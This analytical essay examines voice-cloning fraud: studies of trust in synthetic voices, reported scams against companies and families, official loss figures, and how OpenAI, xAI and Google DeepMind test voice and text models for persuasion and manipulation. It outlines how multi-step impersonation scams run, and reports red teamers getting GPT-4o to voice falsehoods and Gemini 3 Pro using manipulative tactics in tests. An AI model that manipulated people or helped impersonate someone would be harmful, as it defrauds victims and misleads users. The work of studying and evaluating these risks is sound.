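People who notice something wrong with a voice may still go along with it. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), researchers held interviews in which one interviewer's voice was a fairly poor synthetic copy. None of the interviewees showed suspicion during the conversation, but several said afterwards that the voice had seemed strange. One said, "since I trust you both, I just went [with] it". The researchers thought the trusted setting probably mattered more than whether people already knew the interviewer's voice.

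Bhatti and colleagues cite similar findings from older research by Tu and colleagues, in which people who received simulated scam calls often complied despite expressing suspicion. ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) reports that people who had entered digits from a Social Security number said the company name on the caller ID had helped convince them, although most remained suspicious. ViKing, an automated calling system, has since persuaded many of the 240 people in a controlled experiment to reveal sensitive information, including some who had been explicitly warned about such calls. That experiment tested a complete system, so it cannot show how much the voice contributed.

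In a study described in Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*, Neil Kirk told some of the 300 Scottish participants that AI can convincingly reproduce Scottish accents and dialects. They became less likely to assume that a voice was human, but no better at distinguishing human voices from AI ones. General warnings about scams had little effect on their own. Kirk measured judgements about voices, so the study does not show whether people would also be more cautious about a caller's requests.

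*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to testing a known voice, but it included only seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair volunteered a voice for cloning, and the other received a simulated scam call that used the clone and appeared to come from the volunteer's number. The researchers concluded from participants' accounts that the combination of voice and number was highly persuasive.

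The listeners in this study knew the speaker, a condition that surveys of strangers cannot reproduce. But the study seems to have had no comparison group, and the familiar voice always came with a trusted number. A call from the same number in a different voice might have worked nearly as well, especially since people in the earlier research gave caller ID a lot of weight. As a defence, participants suggested agreeing on a codeword in advance. This tests the caller's knowledge, so it would work even if nobody could tell the cloned voice from the real one.

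### A familiar voice with an emotional tone

Vocal identity and emotion could strengthen each other, because a parent responds more urgently to a son's distress than to a stranger's. They could also interfere with each other, since a clone that sounds convincing in a calm sentence might sound wrong to a parent who knows how the son sounds when he is frightened.

No known experiment varies both the familiarity of a voice and its emotional tone. Bhatti and colleagues varied the tone but used unfamiliar speakers. The study of relatives and friends used familiar voices but reported no comparison of calm and emotional versions. In the sister scenario, the relationship was imaginary and the distress came with its own story.

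A suitable experiment would need four groups, who would hear the same harmless request from a familiar or an unfamiliar voice, in a calm or a distressed tone. If F and U stand for the familiar and unfamiliar voices, the quantity of interest is

[Y(F, distressed) − Y(F, calm)] − [Y(U, distressed) − Y(U, calm)].

If distress raised compliance from 10% to 15% for an unfamiliar voice and from 30% to 50% for a familiar one, its effect would be 15 points larger for the familiar voice. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about 16 points, so the experiment could easily miss even an effect this large. It would require 400 listeners, each with a friend or relative willing to have their voice cloned. Because a convincing distressed call could frighten people, the researchers would have to warn participants that they might receive one, which would make them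 more suspicious.

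## Reported voice-cloning scams

Unlike the experiments, real scams involve a voice the victim knows and money the victim could lose. But nobody can repeat a scam call in a different voice to see whether it would still have worked. Police and journalists usually hear about a call only after it has ended, so they often have to judge from the victim's memory whether the voice was synthetic.

### Calls to companies

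In March 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like his boss, the chief executive of its German parent. The caller told him to pay a supplier in Hungary within the hour, and he sent €220,000. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, told *The Wall Street Journal* that he had recognized his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. That recognition was the main evidence that the voice was AI-generated, but a good mimic could have made the same impression. Investigators had no suspect when the story appeared.

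The evidence is better for a fraud against the engineering firm Arup in 2024. Arshad (2026) recounts in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* that a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. The worker had suspected phishing but dropped the suspicion because the other people on the call, all of them fake, looked and sounded like familiar colleagues. One mimic could not have copied several faces, so synthetic media is the most likely explanation. Because the worker saw faces as well as hearing voices, it is impossible to tell how much the voices contributed.

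The largest alleged scheme became public in November 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. The Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", which news reports call AI. The fraud allegedly ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and took more than $129 million, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). The three men are awaiting extradition, and no court has tested the allegations.

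ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes an alleged scheme in which the imitated voice was one of several steps. An employee, often in accounting, received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The defendants then used AI in a phone or video call to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. The employee was then sent to someone posing as a lawyer at a major firm, who gave the payment instructions. Soall allegedly spent most of his time on the scheme posing as lawyers from the UK, using a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call".

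The employee had probably never heard the lawyer's real voice, so the impersonator who finally asked for the money gained little or nothing from sounding like the lawyer. The impersonator relied on a lawyer's professional authority and on the story the supposed executive had already told. The script also included language to stop employees from discussing the matter with colleagues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026).

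*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes an attempted scam in which an employee of a New York investment firm authorized a $2.85 million transfer in October 2024. The employee had received a message from the supposed chief executive about a nondisclosure agreement, with instructions to contact a lawyer. Edelson mentions no call from the executive, so the scam may not have used a familiar voice. The firm's operations department stopped the payment at the last moment, without needing to recognize a fake voice.

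Prosecutors list six victims, whose losses range from $2.7 million for a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million for a British financial technology company. The six lost $31.9 million in total, an average of $5.3 million. If the remaining victims lost similar amounts, there were about 24 in all. The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies, so only about one in a hundred, or fewer, would have paid. If the remaining victims lost less, there were more of them, and a larger share of the targeted companies paid. Even so, the figures fit Heiding and colleagues' argument that a scam with a low success rate can still be very profitable.

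### Imitations of officials

In February 2025, callers posing as the Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff phoned some of Italy's best-known businesspeople. They asked for about €1 million to free journalists supposedly held hostage in the Middle East, and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later froze in a Dutch account. News reports attributed the imitation to AI, but Crosetto often appears on television, so a human mimic would also have had plenty of speech to copy.

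In October 2026, a Florida resident received a voicemail that appeared to come from Steve Moser of the Osceola County sheriff's office, as part of a fake arrest-warrant scam. The resident may not have known Moser's voice. Sheriff Chris Blackmon told the television station News6 that the scammers had cloned Moser's voice and used his picture. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) calls Moser the sheriff, although News6 identified him as a captain. Cole reports no loss and gives no technical evidence of cloning, only Blackmon's statement.

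The voice's resemblance to Moser's would help only if the resident had met him or looked up a video of him. Otherwise, any authoritative voice might have worked as well, since his name and photograph could make the threat of arrest believable on their own.

The best-documented voice clone was used to try to influence voting, not to steal. In January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to save their vote for November. Recordings survived, and the magician Paul Carpenter told NBC News that he had made the audio with AI. The political consultant Steve Kramer admitted commissioning it, and regulators later fined him.

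Nobody knows whether the call kept any voters at home. American voter files record who voted in an election, so a researcher with the list of phone numbers could have compared turnout among people who were called and similar people who weren't. But that comparison would have measured the combined effect of the message and the voice. Isolating the effect of the voice would have required a second group of voters to hear the same words from an unknown speaker.

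### A kidnapping that never happened

Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number one morning in May 2026. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played a few seconds of what sounded like her daughter crying, apologizing and saying she was scared. Del Mastro followed the man's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. When she finally phoned her daughter, she learned that her daughter had been at work the whole time.

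Del Mastro told the television station ABC7 that it was her daughter's voice "having an absolute panic attack". Arshad, who retells the case, cites no recording or analysis, and the police were still investigating. The evidence of cloning is therefore that Del Mastro recognized a distressed voice she heard briefly, after a stranger had told her whose it was.

Here the story came first and could have made the voice easier to accept, whereas in the usual account of a cloned voice, the listener recognizes the speaker before hearing the request. Crying also changes a speaker's pitch, breathing and articulation, which would give a listener fewer familiar details to check. A parent who noticed something strange might attribute it to fear.

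After those few seconds, a stranger did most of the talking. He asked whether anyone was with her, told her not to speak, and ordered her to get dressed and leave the house. These commands kept her away from people who might have doubted the story and left her little time to think. The imitation may have been essential at first, but it cannot by itself explain why she complied for five hours.

### What the callers had besides the voice

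The cases combined vocal identity with other kinds of influence in different ways:

| Case | Did the target know the voice? | Displayed distress | Source of urgency | Authority | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British energy firm | Yes | None reported | One-hour deadline | Chief executive of the parent company | Payment to a supplier |
| Arup | Yes | None reported | None reported | Chief financial officer | Confidential transaction |
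| Alleged $129 million scheme | Executives, probably; lawyers, probably not | None reported | None reported | Executives and lawyers | Confidential transaction |
| Italian minister | Yes, at least from public appearances | None reported | Hostages in danger | Government minister | Ransom with a promised refund |
| Florida voicemail | Unknown | None reported | Threat of arrest | Sheriff's officer | Outstanding warrant |
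| Biden robocall | Yes, from public appearances | None reported | Primary two days away | President | Save your vote |
| California kidnapping | Yes | Crying and panic | Threat to the daughter's life | None; the caller used threats | Kidnapping by a cartel |

The voice sounded distressed in only one of the seven cases. The others are evidence about imitation and have little bearing on the emotional controls that speech companies sell. Sobbing would be out of place in most of them, and would probably arouse suspicion if it came from a chief executive asking for a supplier's invoice to be paid.

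Urgency is also easy to misattribute. A one-hour deadline or a threat of arrest is part of the content, because it appears in a transcript. The caller may have reinforced it by speaking quickly or loudly, but news reports rarely describe delivery in enough detail to tell. The California case is a partial exception, because Del Mastro described the man as "barking orders".

The effects of the voice and the story can depend on each other, so it would be a mistake to assign each a fixed share of the result. Suppose a parent would pay a kidnapper 5% of the time after hearing the story alone, 5% after hearing a familiar voice make an odd request without the story, and 30% after hearing both. Most of the effect would come from the combination. Removing either element would lower compliance by 25 points, so estimating their contributions this way would give a total of 50 points, more than the 30%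 compliance rate.

Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people tend to lower their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. If a resemblance is enough, a clone doesn't have to be perfect. But a caller with a similar voice could sometimes benefit from the same effect without a clone, particularly after telling the victim whom to expect.

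### Similar frauds without cloned voices

Criminals were faking kidnappings over the phone before they could cheaply clone a daughter's voice. In 2017 the FBI described "virtual kidnapping" calls in which parents heard a woman screaming for help and mistook her for their child. Investigators had identified about 80 victims, who lost about $87,000 in total. Any woman who sounded frightened could play the part, because much of the resemblance came from the parents' fear and expectation.

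In the more common "grandparent scam", a caller claims to be a relative who has been arrested or injured and needs money. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported in December 2018 that people had lost about $41 million in a year to impostors posing as relatives or friends, up from $26 million the year before. This increase came before convincing voice clones were widely available. Callers could explain an unfamiliar voice by saying they had a cold or had been crying, or hand the phone to a supposed lawyer.

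Fraud against companies also succeeded without imitated voices. In business email compromise, criminals send payment instructions that appear to come from an executive, supplier or other trusted contact. Mahoning Matters reports that one scheme took about $215 million from more than 1,000 victims and a jury in Ohio convicted three of its members in April 2026. Another took more than $38 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Transnational Email Fraud Scheme Nets Prison Terms for Four Defendants*. Neither account mentions a cloned voice.

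The Ohio scheme took an average of roughly $215,000 per victim, compared with $5.3 million for the six companies that prosecutors listed in the alleged AI scheme. The voice may not explain that difference, because the AI scheme targeted people who could transfer very large sums, and prosecutors may have listed some of the worst losses. An email scheme aimed at the same employees would be a much better comparison.

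Arrest-warrant scams allow a closer comparison because scammers evidently used the same story with and without a reported clone. Cole found reports of similar calls in Georgia and Pennsylvania in the same month as the Florida voicemail. Those reports did not explicitly mention voice cloning, although they noted that some callers sounded like local officers. Nobody has published how many people received each kind of call or how many of them paid, so it isn't known which worked better.

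These older frauds show that large losses can occur without cloning, but cloning may still make such scams more effective. For example, a stranger who claims to have a cold might fool one grandmother in a hundred, while a good clone might fool three. Cloning could also fool people who would have rejected the older version, such as a mother who insists on hearing her daughter speak before she pays.

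### Confirming that a voice was cloned

Strong evidence that a call used a cloned voice could come from specialist analysis of a recording, an admission by the person who made the audio, or cloning software found on a suspect's computer. The Biden robocall was recorded and led to admissions, but for most scam calls the only evidence is a phone number and the victim's memory.

A person may correctly notice that a voice sounds familiar but be wrong about why. The caller could be a mimic, a stranger who happens to sound similar, or someone playing an old recording of the real speaker. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study sometimes mistook two different people for one, even though they were not frightened or expecting to hear a relative.

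TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* describes a scam call in which it was unclear how the voice was faked. A user of the social network X received a call from someone who sounded like the user's wife and wanted a credit card number to pay for petrol. The voice was convincing apart from an odd cadence. The user refused because the real wife was at home and drove an electric car. The user thought the replies came too quickly for AI and guessed that the caller had used a voice filter.

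Fast replies don't rule out AI, since full-duplex models can respond almost immediately. A filter that made a stranger sound like the wife could also be a form of voice cloning, with a human choosing the words and timing. The user regretted not recording the call. Without a recording, an investigator cannot tell whether the voice came from a speech model, a filter, or a talented impersonator.

Even an indictment may leave the method unclear. Bot Mutiny points out that prosecutors in the $129 million case did not name the tools or explain how the imitation worked. They may have recordings or seized devices that will become public at trial. Until then, outsiders have good reason to think investigators found evidence of AI, but cannot judge how convincing the voices were or how often the defendants used them.

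Publicity about voice cloning could also increase reports of it, even if criminals used it no more often. A parent who mistook a stranger's scream for a daughter's in 2015 would probably have blamed panic, but a parent in 2026 would have heard about cloning and might blame AI. Reports could also undercount cloning, because someone fooled by a very good clone may never suspect that the voice was synthetic, especially if the scammer imitated someone the victim didn't know.

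### Official figures

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with total losses of $20.877 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 were labelled "AI Related" and accounted for $893.3 million, or 4.3% of all losses. The trade publication PPC Land reports that staff applied the label only when the person complaining mentioned AI, and that 2025 was the first year it was used, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

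| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical and customer support | $2,135 million | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Personal data breach | $1,315 million | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
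| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

The AI-related label covers cloned voices, videos of celebrities recommending investments, and chatbots that write romantic messages. Investment fraud made up 71% of the losses. The closest category to voice cloning is "distress scams", in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in an emergency. These accounted for just over $5 million, about 0.6% of the AI-related total. That amount doesn't cover all voice cloning, because it excludes cloned executives and cloned celebrities in investment advertisements.

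Complaints that mention AI involved an average loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the types of fraud involved. Without investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 for complaints that mention AI and $13,100 for all complaints. The remaining gap could reflect differences between victims or schemes rather than AI making fraud more damaging.

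The alleged $129 million fraud suggests that the label misses many losses involving AI. The losses may not have been spread evenly over the 20 months, but if they were, about $77 million would fall in 2025, more than twice the $30.3 million that the FBI recorded for all business email compromise in which complainants mentioned AI. Some victims were outside the United States. Other companies may have reported the theft without realizing that AI was involved, or may not have reported it to the centre at all.

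Cole mentions that a private bank transferred $108 million after scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner in February 2026. That is about 20 times the FBI's total for distress scams in 2025. Companies can lose far more per call than families can, so the total amount stolen is a poor measure of how many people these scams affect.

Older adults accounted for $352 million of the AI-related losses, according to AARP, an American organization for older people. This is about 39% of the total, although people aged 60 or over filed only 14% of the AI-related complaints. Older people may have more savings to lose, and the total includes every kind of AI-related fraud, so the difference does not show that they are easier to fool with a cloned voice. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, found no difference by age in how often people fell victim to scams.

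The same survey estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, and 12% of the scams respondents reported involved AI or a deepfake. The FBI's label covers 2.2% of complaints. The two percentages measure different things, since the survey includes people who never contacted the authorities, and neither isolates voice cloning. Estimates of total losses also vary. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) gives a figure more than twice Gallup's. For reported losses, the FBI's total is $20.9 billion, while Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives $15.9 billion.

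AARP reports that investment scams were also the largest category in the FTC's figures for 2025, at $7.9 billion. The FTC groups impostor scams by whom the scammer claimed to be, such as a relative, a business or a government agency, and has no separate category for cloned voices. When people are tricked into making payments, the British banking association UK Finance likewise classifies the cases by the type of story the scammer told, including "CEO fraud" and impersonation of the police or a bank. It reported £450.7 million of such losses for 2024, with no separate category for cloning.

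### What case reports leave out

A collection of successful cases makes cloned voices seem more effective than they are, because people who hang up on a scammer rarely call the police and failed calls seldom make the news. The TechRadar example became public because someone posted about it, and the attempt on the New York investment firm came out in a much larger prosecution.

Even a complete list of victims would not show whether cloned voices work better than ordinary ones, because it would leave out the failed calls. Suppose police know of 100 people who paid after hearing a cloned voice and 400 who paid after hearing an ordinary one. If criminals made 10,000 calls with clones and 80,000 without, the clones succeeded 1% of the time, twice the 0.5% rate for ordinary voices. If they instead made 40,000 calls with clones and the same 80,000 without, the same victims would mean that clones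 succeeded only 0.25% of the time, half the rate for ordinary voices.

Scammers also choose their targets. They may save a cloned voice for a wealthy company or a parent with a public social media account, and use a cheaper method for everyone else. Larger losses among people who heard clones could then result from who was targeted rather than the voice itself. Records of failed calls would help, but a fair comparison would also require similar targets, stories and requests.

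One reply to these doubts is that the losses are real whatever the mechanism. Del Mastro lost $5,400 whether the voice was a clone, an actor or a recording, and Arup would have lost as much if the story had been more persuasive than the voices. A bank that pauses an unusual transfer, or a company that requires a second employee to approve it, can prevent the loss without knowing how the scam worked, as the operations department in New York did.

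How a scam works still matters for deciding which AI capabilities to worry about. If it works mainly because of its story, criminals who lose access to cloned voices can use ordinary ones and lose little income. The case for worrying about cloned voices is strongest where they defeat a check that used to work. A frightened parent could once ask to speak to the child, and an accountant who distrusted an email could ask for a call with the boss. In the Hong Kong case, the worker was rightly suspicious at first but stopped doubting after seeing and hearing what seemed to be familiar colleagues.

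## How developers test expressive voices

Developers can test a voice before the public hears it and try versions of a model that outside researchers never see. They usually publish the results in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a release. OpenAI's August 2024 card for GPT-4o, the speech-to-speech model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, includes one of the largest experiments so far on whether a synthetic voice can change political opinions.

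### The GPT-4o persuasion study

At the time, OpenAI tracked four kinds of dangerous capability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. These were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, autonomous action by the model, and persuasion. OpenAI would not release a model that crossed the high-risk threshold in any category until safeguards had lowered the rating to medium. Persuasion was the only category that OpenAI tested in audio as well as text.

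More than 3,800 people took part in the voice study. They all lived in US states where three election forecasters considered the Senate race safe, presumably so that the experiment could not influence a close contest. Some listened to an audio clip made by either GPT-4o or a person, while others talked with GPT-4o's voice or another human. OpenAI measured how far participants' hypothetical party preferences shifted, then surveyed them again a week later.

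| Format | AI effect as a share of the human effect | AI effect a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Audio clip | 78% | −0.72% |
| Conversation | 65% | 0.8% |

The figures in the last column are probably percentage points of opinion, not shares of the human effect. Either way, they are close to zero, and the minus sign indicates a slight shift away from the clip's position. The voice was low risk under the thresholds OpenAI had registered before the study.

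GPT-4o's text received a higher risk rating. In a separate study of selected political topics, OpenAI compared articles and chatbots powered by GPT-4o with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall, but it did better than the professionals in three of twelve comparisons, which put it just above the threshold for medium risk. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, so written persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model.

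Three wins out of twelve is modest, since two equally persuasive writers would each win about six times if a win means a higher average. The rating evidently depended on GPT-4o's best results, which is reasonable in a test of what a model can do.

The two ratings aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that GPT-4o was more persuasive in writing than in speech. The text study measured opinions on political topics, while the voice study measured party preferences, which many people hold for decades. The human competitors also differed, and GPT-4o's voice might have seemed more persuasive if it had been compared with a magazine article instead of a live human conversation.

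### What the comparison with people leaves open

GPT-4o and the human speakers used different words as well as different voices. The study therefore compared

Y(AI words, AI voice) with Y(human words, human voice),

and the gap between them could come from either part. Nobody read GPT-4o's words as text or heard them in a flat voice.

Suppose the human conversations had an effect of 100 units and GPT-4o's had an effect of 65. GPT-4o's words alone might have produced 60 units, with the voice adding only 5. Or the words might have produced 30 and the voice 35, in which case speaking more than doubled the effect. OpenAI would have found the same 65% in both cases, but a more expressive voice would be an obvious concern only in the second.

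OpenAI could have separated these possibilities for the audio clips by showing one group the transcript and playing another group a monotone reading. That would be harder for the conversations, because the voice can affect the words.

A ratio also doesn't show how large the effects are. An AI conversation that is 65% as persuasive as a human one would shift preferences by 6.5 points if the human shifted them by 10, but by only 0.65 if the human shifted them by 1. Small effects would also make the ratio unreliable. With five groups of 760 people each, for instance, and a preference that about half of them share, each group's difference from a control group would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Asking everyone the same question before and after would narrow this margin, but the ratio could still vary a great deal by chance because both of its numbers are uncertain.

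The result after a week is reassuring about elections, because a voter who has returned to their original opinion by polling day will vote as they would have anyway. It matters much less for fraud, because a scam caller needs the effect to last only until the victim sends the money.

OpenAI's comparison with people also leaves out cost. Heiding and colleagues' reasoning about scam calls implies that a voice 65% as effective as a human canvasser would give a campaign more persuasion for its money if each call cost less than 65% as much as a canvasser's.

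### Emotive speech and transcript scoring

OpenAI hired more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave. Together they spoke 45 languages, and their fields included persuasion, psychology and misinformation. They got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. Text models had the same weakness, but some red teamers worried that falsehoods would be more persuasive as audio, especially if someone told the model to speak emotively or emphatically.

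The red teamers were concerned that an emotive reading might persuade more people than a plain one. OpenAI responds in the card by citing the low rating from its persuasion study, but its account of the study describes no comparison between emotive and plain readings. A voice could be less persuasive than a human's on average and still become much more persuasive when it sounds frightened or certain.

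For most of its other safety tests, OpenAI used a text-to-speech system to read existing written prompts to GPT-4o. It scored transcripts of the replies, except where the sound itself was the problem, such as an unauthorized imitation of someone's voice.

GPT-4o's answers, graded this way, avoided unsafe content 93% of the time in audio and 95% in text. The model complied with harmless requests 82% of the time in audio and 81% in text. These figures are good evidence that training a model to refuse harmful requests in writing carries over to speech, because a refusal consists mostly of words. However, they don't measure tone. If the model introduced a conspiracy theory with "some people claim" in an awestruck voice, a grader reading the transcript would see only the caution.

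OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic prompts may not reflect the intonation, background noise and overlapping speech of real users, and that transcripts omit anything in the model's audio other than words, such as sound effects. Testers also found anecdotal evidence that poor recordings, echoes and interruptions made GPT-4o's safety training less reliable, an effect that tests with clean prompts would miss.

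In one set of tests, OpenAI varied the user's voice to check whether GPT-4o treated people with different accents differently. It gave the model the same kinds of prompt in three of OpenAI's own system voices and in 27 English voices from speakers in many countries, and found no variation in safety behaviour. GPT-4o answered in a single fixed voice, "Shimmer", throughout. A test of persuasive delivery would instead vary the model's voice and measure how people respond.

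The card also discusses emotional reliance, noting that some users in early testing spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these remarks harmless but planned to study longer periods of use, which it later did in the 28-day trial with the MIT Media Lab.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework when it revised the policy in April 2025. The new version covers only capabilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models should behave,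 restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

There is a reasonable case for this decision, because a persuasive chatbot usually needs time and many conversations to do great damage, which gives journalists, opponents and the company a chance to respond. OpenAI's own study had found that the effect of GPT-4o's voice almost disappeared within a week. The argument is weaker for fraud, because a stolen payment can be hard to recover, but losses in the recorded voice-cloning cases are far below hundreds of billions of dollars.

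The drawback of the decision is that OpenAI no longer has to measure persuasion before it releases a model. A rule against political campaigning restricts how customers use a voice, and investigators can catch some who break it, but neither measures how persuasive the voice is.

### Testing GPT-Live

By July 2026, when OpenAI released its full-duplex GPT-Live models, the framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the company's safety advisers decided neither model could plausibly reach high risk in any of the three areas without help from the text models it passes harder questions to. The card contains no persuasion study.

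OpenAI's new tests are designed around how people talk to a voice model. One set starts with recordings from users who agreed to share them. OpenAI transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and grades that response for safety. For the other set, OpenAI writes difficult prompts based on its safety policies and converts them to speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the Advanced Voice Mode model it replaced. Higher scores are better.

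| Category | Real prompts: old model | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: old model | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

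On real prompts, GPT-Live-1 scored lower than the old model only in emotional reliance, which was also its lowest-scoring category. OpenAI notes that the drop from 0.88 to 0.82 is not statistically significant, but the decline could still be real. If each score were a pass rate based on 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a decline of 13 percentage points to an improvement of 1 point.

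The choice of prompts probably also favoured the new model, because OpenAI built these tests from cases that the old models had not yet handled ideally. For the same reason, the scores are much lower than they would be in ordinary conversations, so a score of 0.82 does not mean that GPT-Live-1 mishandles emotional reliance in 18% of them.

On the synthetic prompts, by contrast, GPT-Live-1 improved from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI explains that those prompts test clear, deliberately constructed risks, whereas real users are more ambiguous, have longer histories with the model and keep trying to steer it. This difference matters especially for emotional reliance, which usually develops over many conversations. A synthetic prompt might have a user announce that the chatbot is their only friend, while a real user might never say so and only mention in passing every few days that they have cancelled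 another evening out. The smaller GPT-Live-1 mini similarly improved from 0.72 to 0.89 on the synthetic prompts but stayed at 0.78 on the real ones.

OpenAI calls these tests "voice-native", but the card does not mention grading the tone of the reply. If graders check only the words, they could approve a reply that suggests a lonely user phone a friend but says so in a hurt voice. The description of the first test set also does not make clear whether GPT-Live hears the original recording or receives only the transcript. If it receives only the transcript, the test cannot show how it reacts to the sound of a user crying.

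Red teamers examined some of the risks that the scores leave out. OpenAI had them test GPT-Live without its outer layer of safeguards, once before any safety training and then in two later rounds. They looked for problems including scams and manipulation, impersonation, childlike voices and emotional reliance. The early rounds led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, while the model already followed the rules on voice cloning and impersonation. The card gives no score for scams and manipulation. Red teamers can find out whether a model will play a fake bank clerk, but they know the call is a test, so they cannot measure how many customers would believe it.

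### A word game between two models

xAI still treats harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability, out of concern that a model with superhuman influence over people's beliefs could spread disinformation on a large scale. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, describes a test that involves no people. It is a game called MakeMeSay, which OpenAI developed for an earlier text model. One model tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns, without saying the word itself. It loses if the other model guesses the word. If the codeword were "umbrella", for example, the first model might start a conversation about wet weather.

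Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against Grok 3 Mini, an older and weaker model, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that a model this bad at a simple game probably poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

The game is easy to run and repeat, and it measures a kind of covert influence. But the losing model does not change its position on anything, so a win is closer to manipulated compliance than to persuasion. Someone who is poor at planting a word in conversation could also be very good at frightening a pensioner.

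Grok 4.20 produces only text, so xAI had no voice to test in this case. Playing the game aloud would still not show how a voice affects people, because the listener would be a model. A speech model might have learned to ignore an urgent voice, or to respond strongly to it by imitating people. Researchers would need experiments with people to find out which models, if any, react to tone as humans do.

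### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels" for severe risks. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company must show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, over the course of interactions with it. The misuse must also cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A model that changes opinions but not actions would not qualify, and a recorded message such as the fake Biden call would be hard to fit under this definition because the voter never interacts with the model.

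The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* still describes its manipulation level as exploratory. It also introduces a lower tier of "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set such levels for weapons and for loss of control over AI, but not for manipulation. A voice that helped criminals steal millions of dollars could therefore fall below the framework's only threshold for manipulation.

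Google argues that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, so it recommends against very costly measures to prevent the theft of such a model. OpenAI left persuasion out altogether for similar reasons. The two companies seem to disagree more about whether the harm could become severe enough to be worth testing for than about how it would happen.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tests for this level. Google recruited 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a particular position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Everyone rated their opinion before and afterwards. They could also donate to a related cause or sign a petition, so Google measured behaviour as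 well as belief.

Google compared the groups with odds ratios. If 30% of flashcard readers and 40% of chatbot users signed the petition, the odds would be 0.43 and 0.67, and the odds ratio about 1.6. On most measures Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than the flashcards, but it did not do significantly better than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its results were not close to the "alert threshold", which Google sets below the level itself as an early warning.

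In a second test, Google counted how often the model used manipulative tactics in the experiment and in simulated conversations where another chatbot played the user. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was instructed to persuade, but it was no more effective, so counting manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

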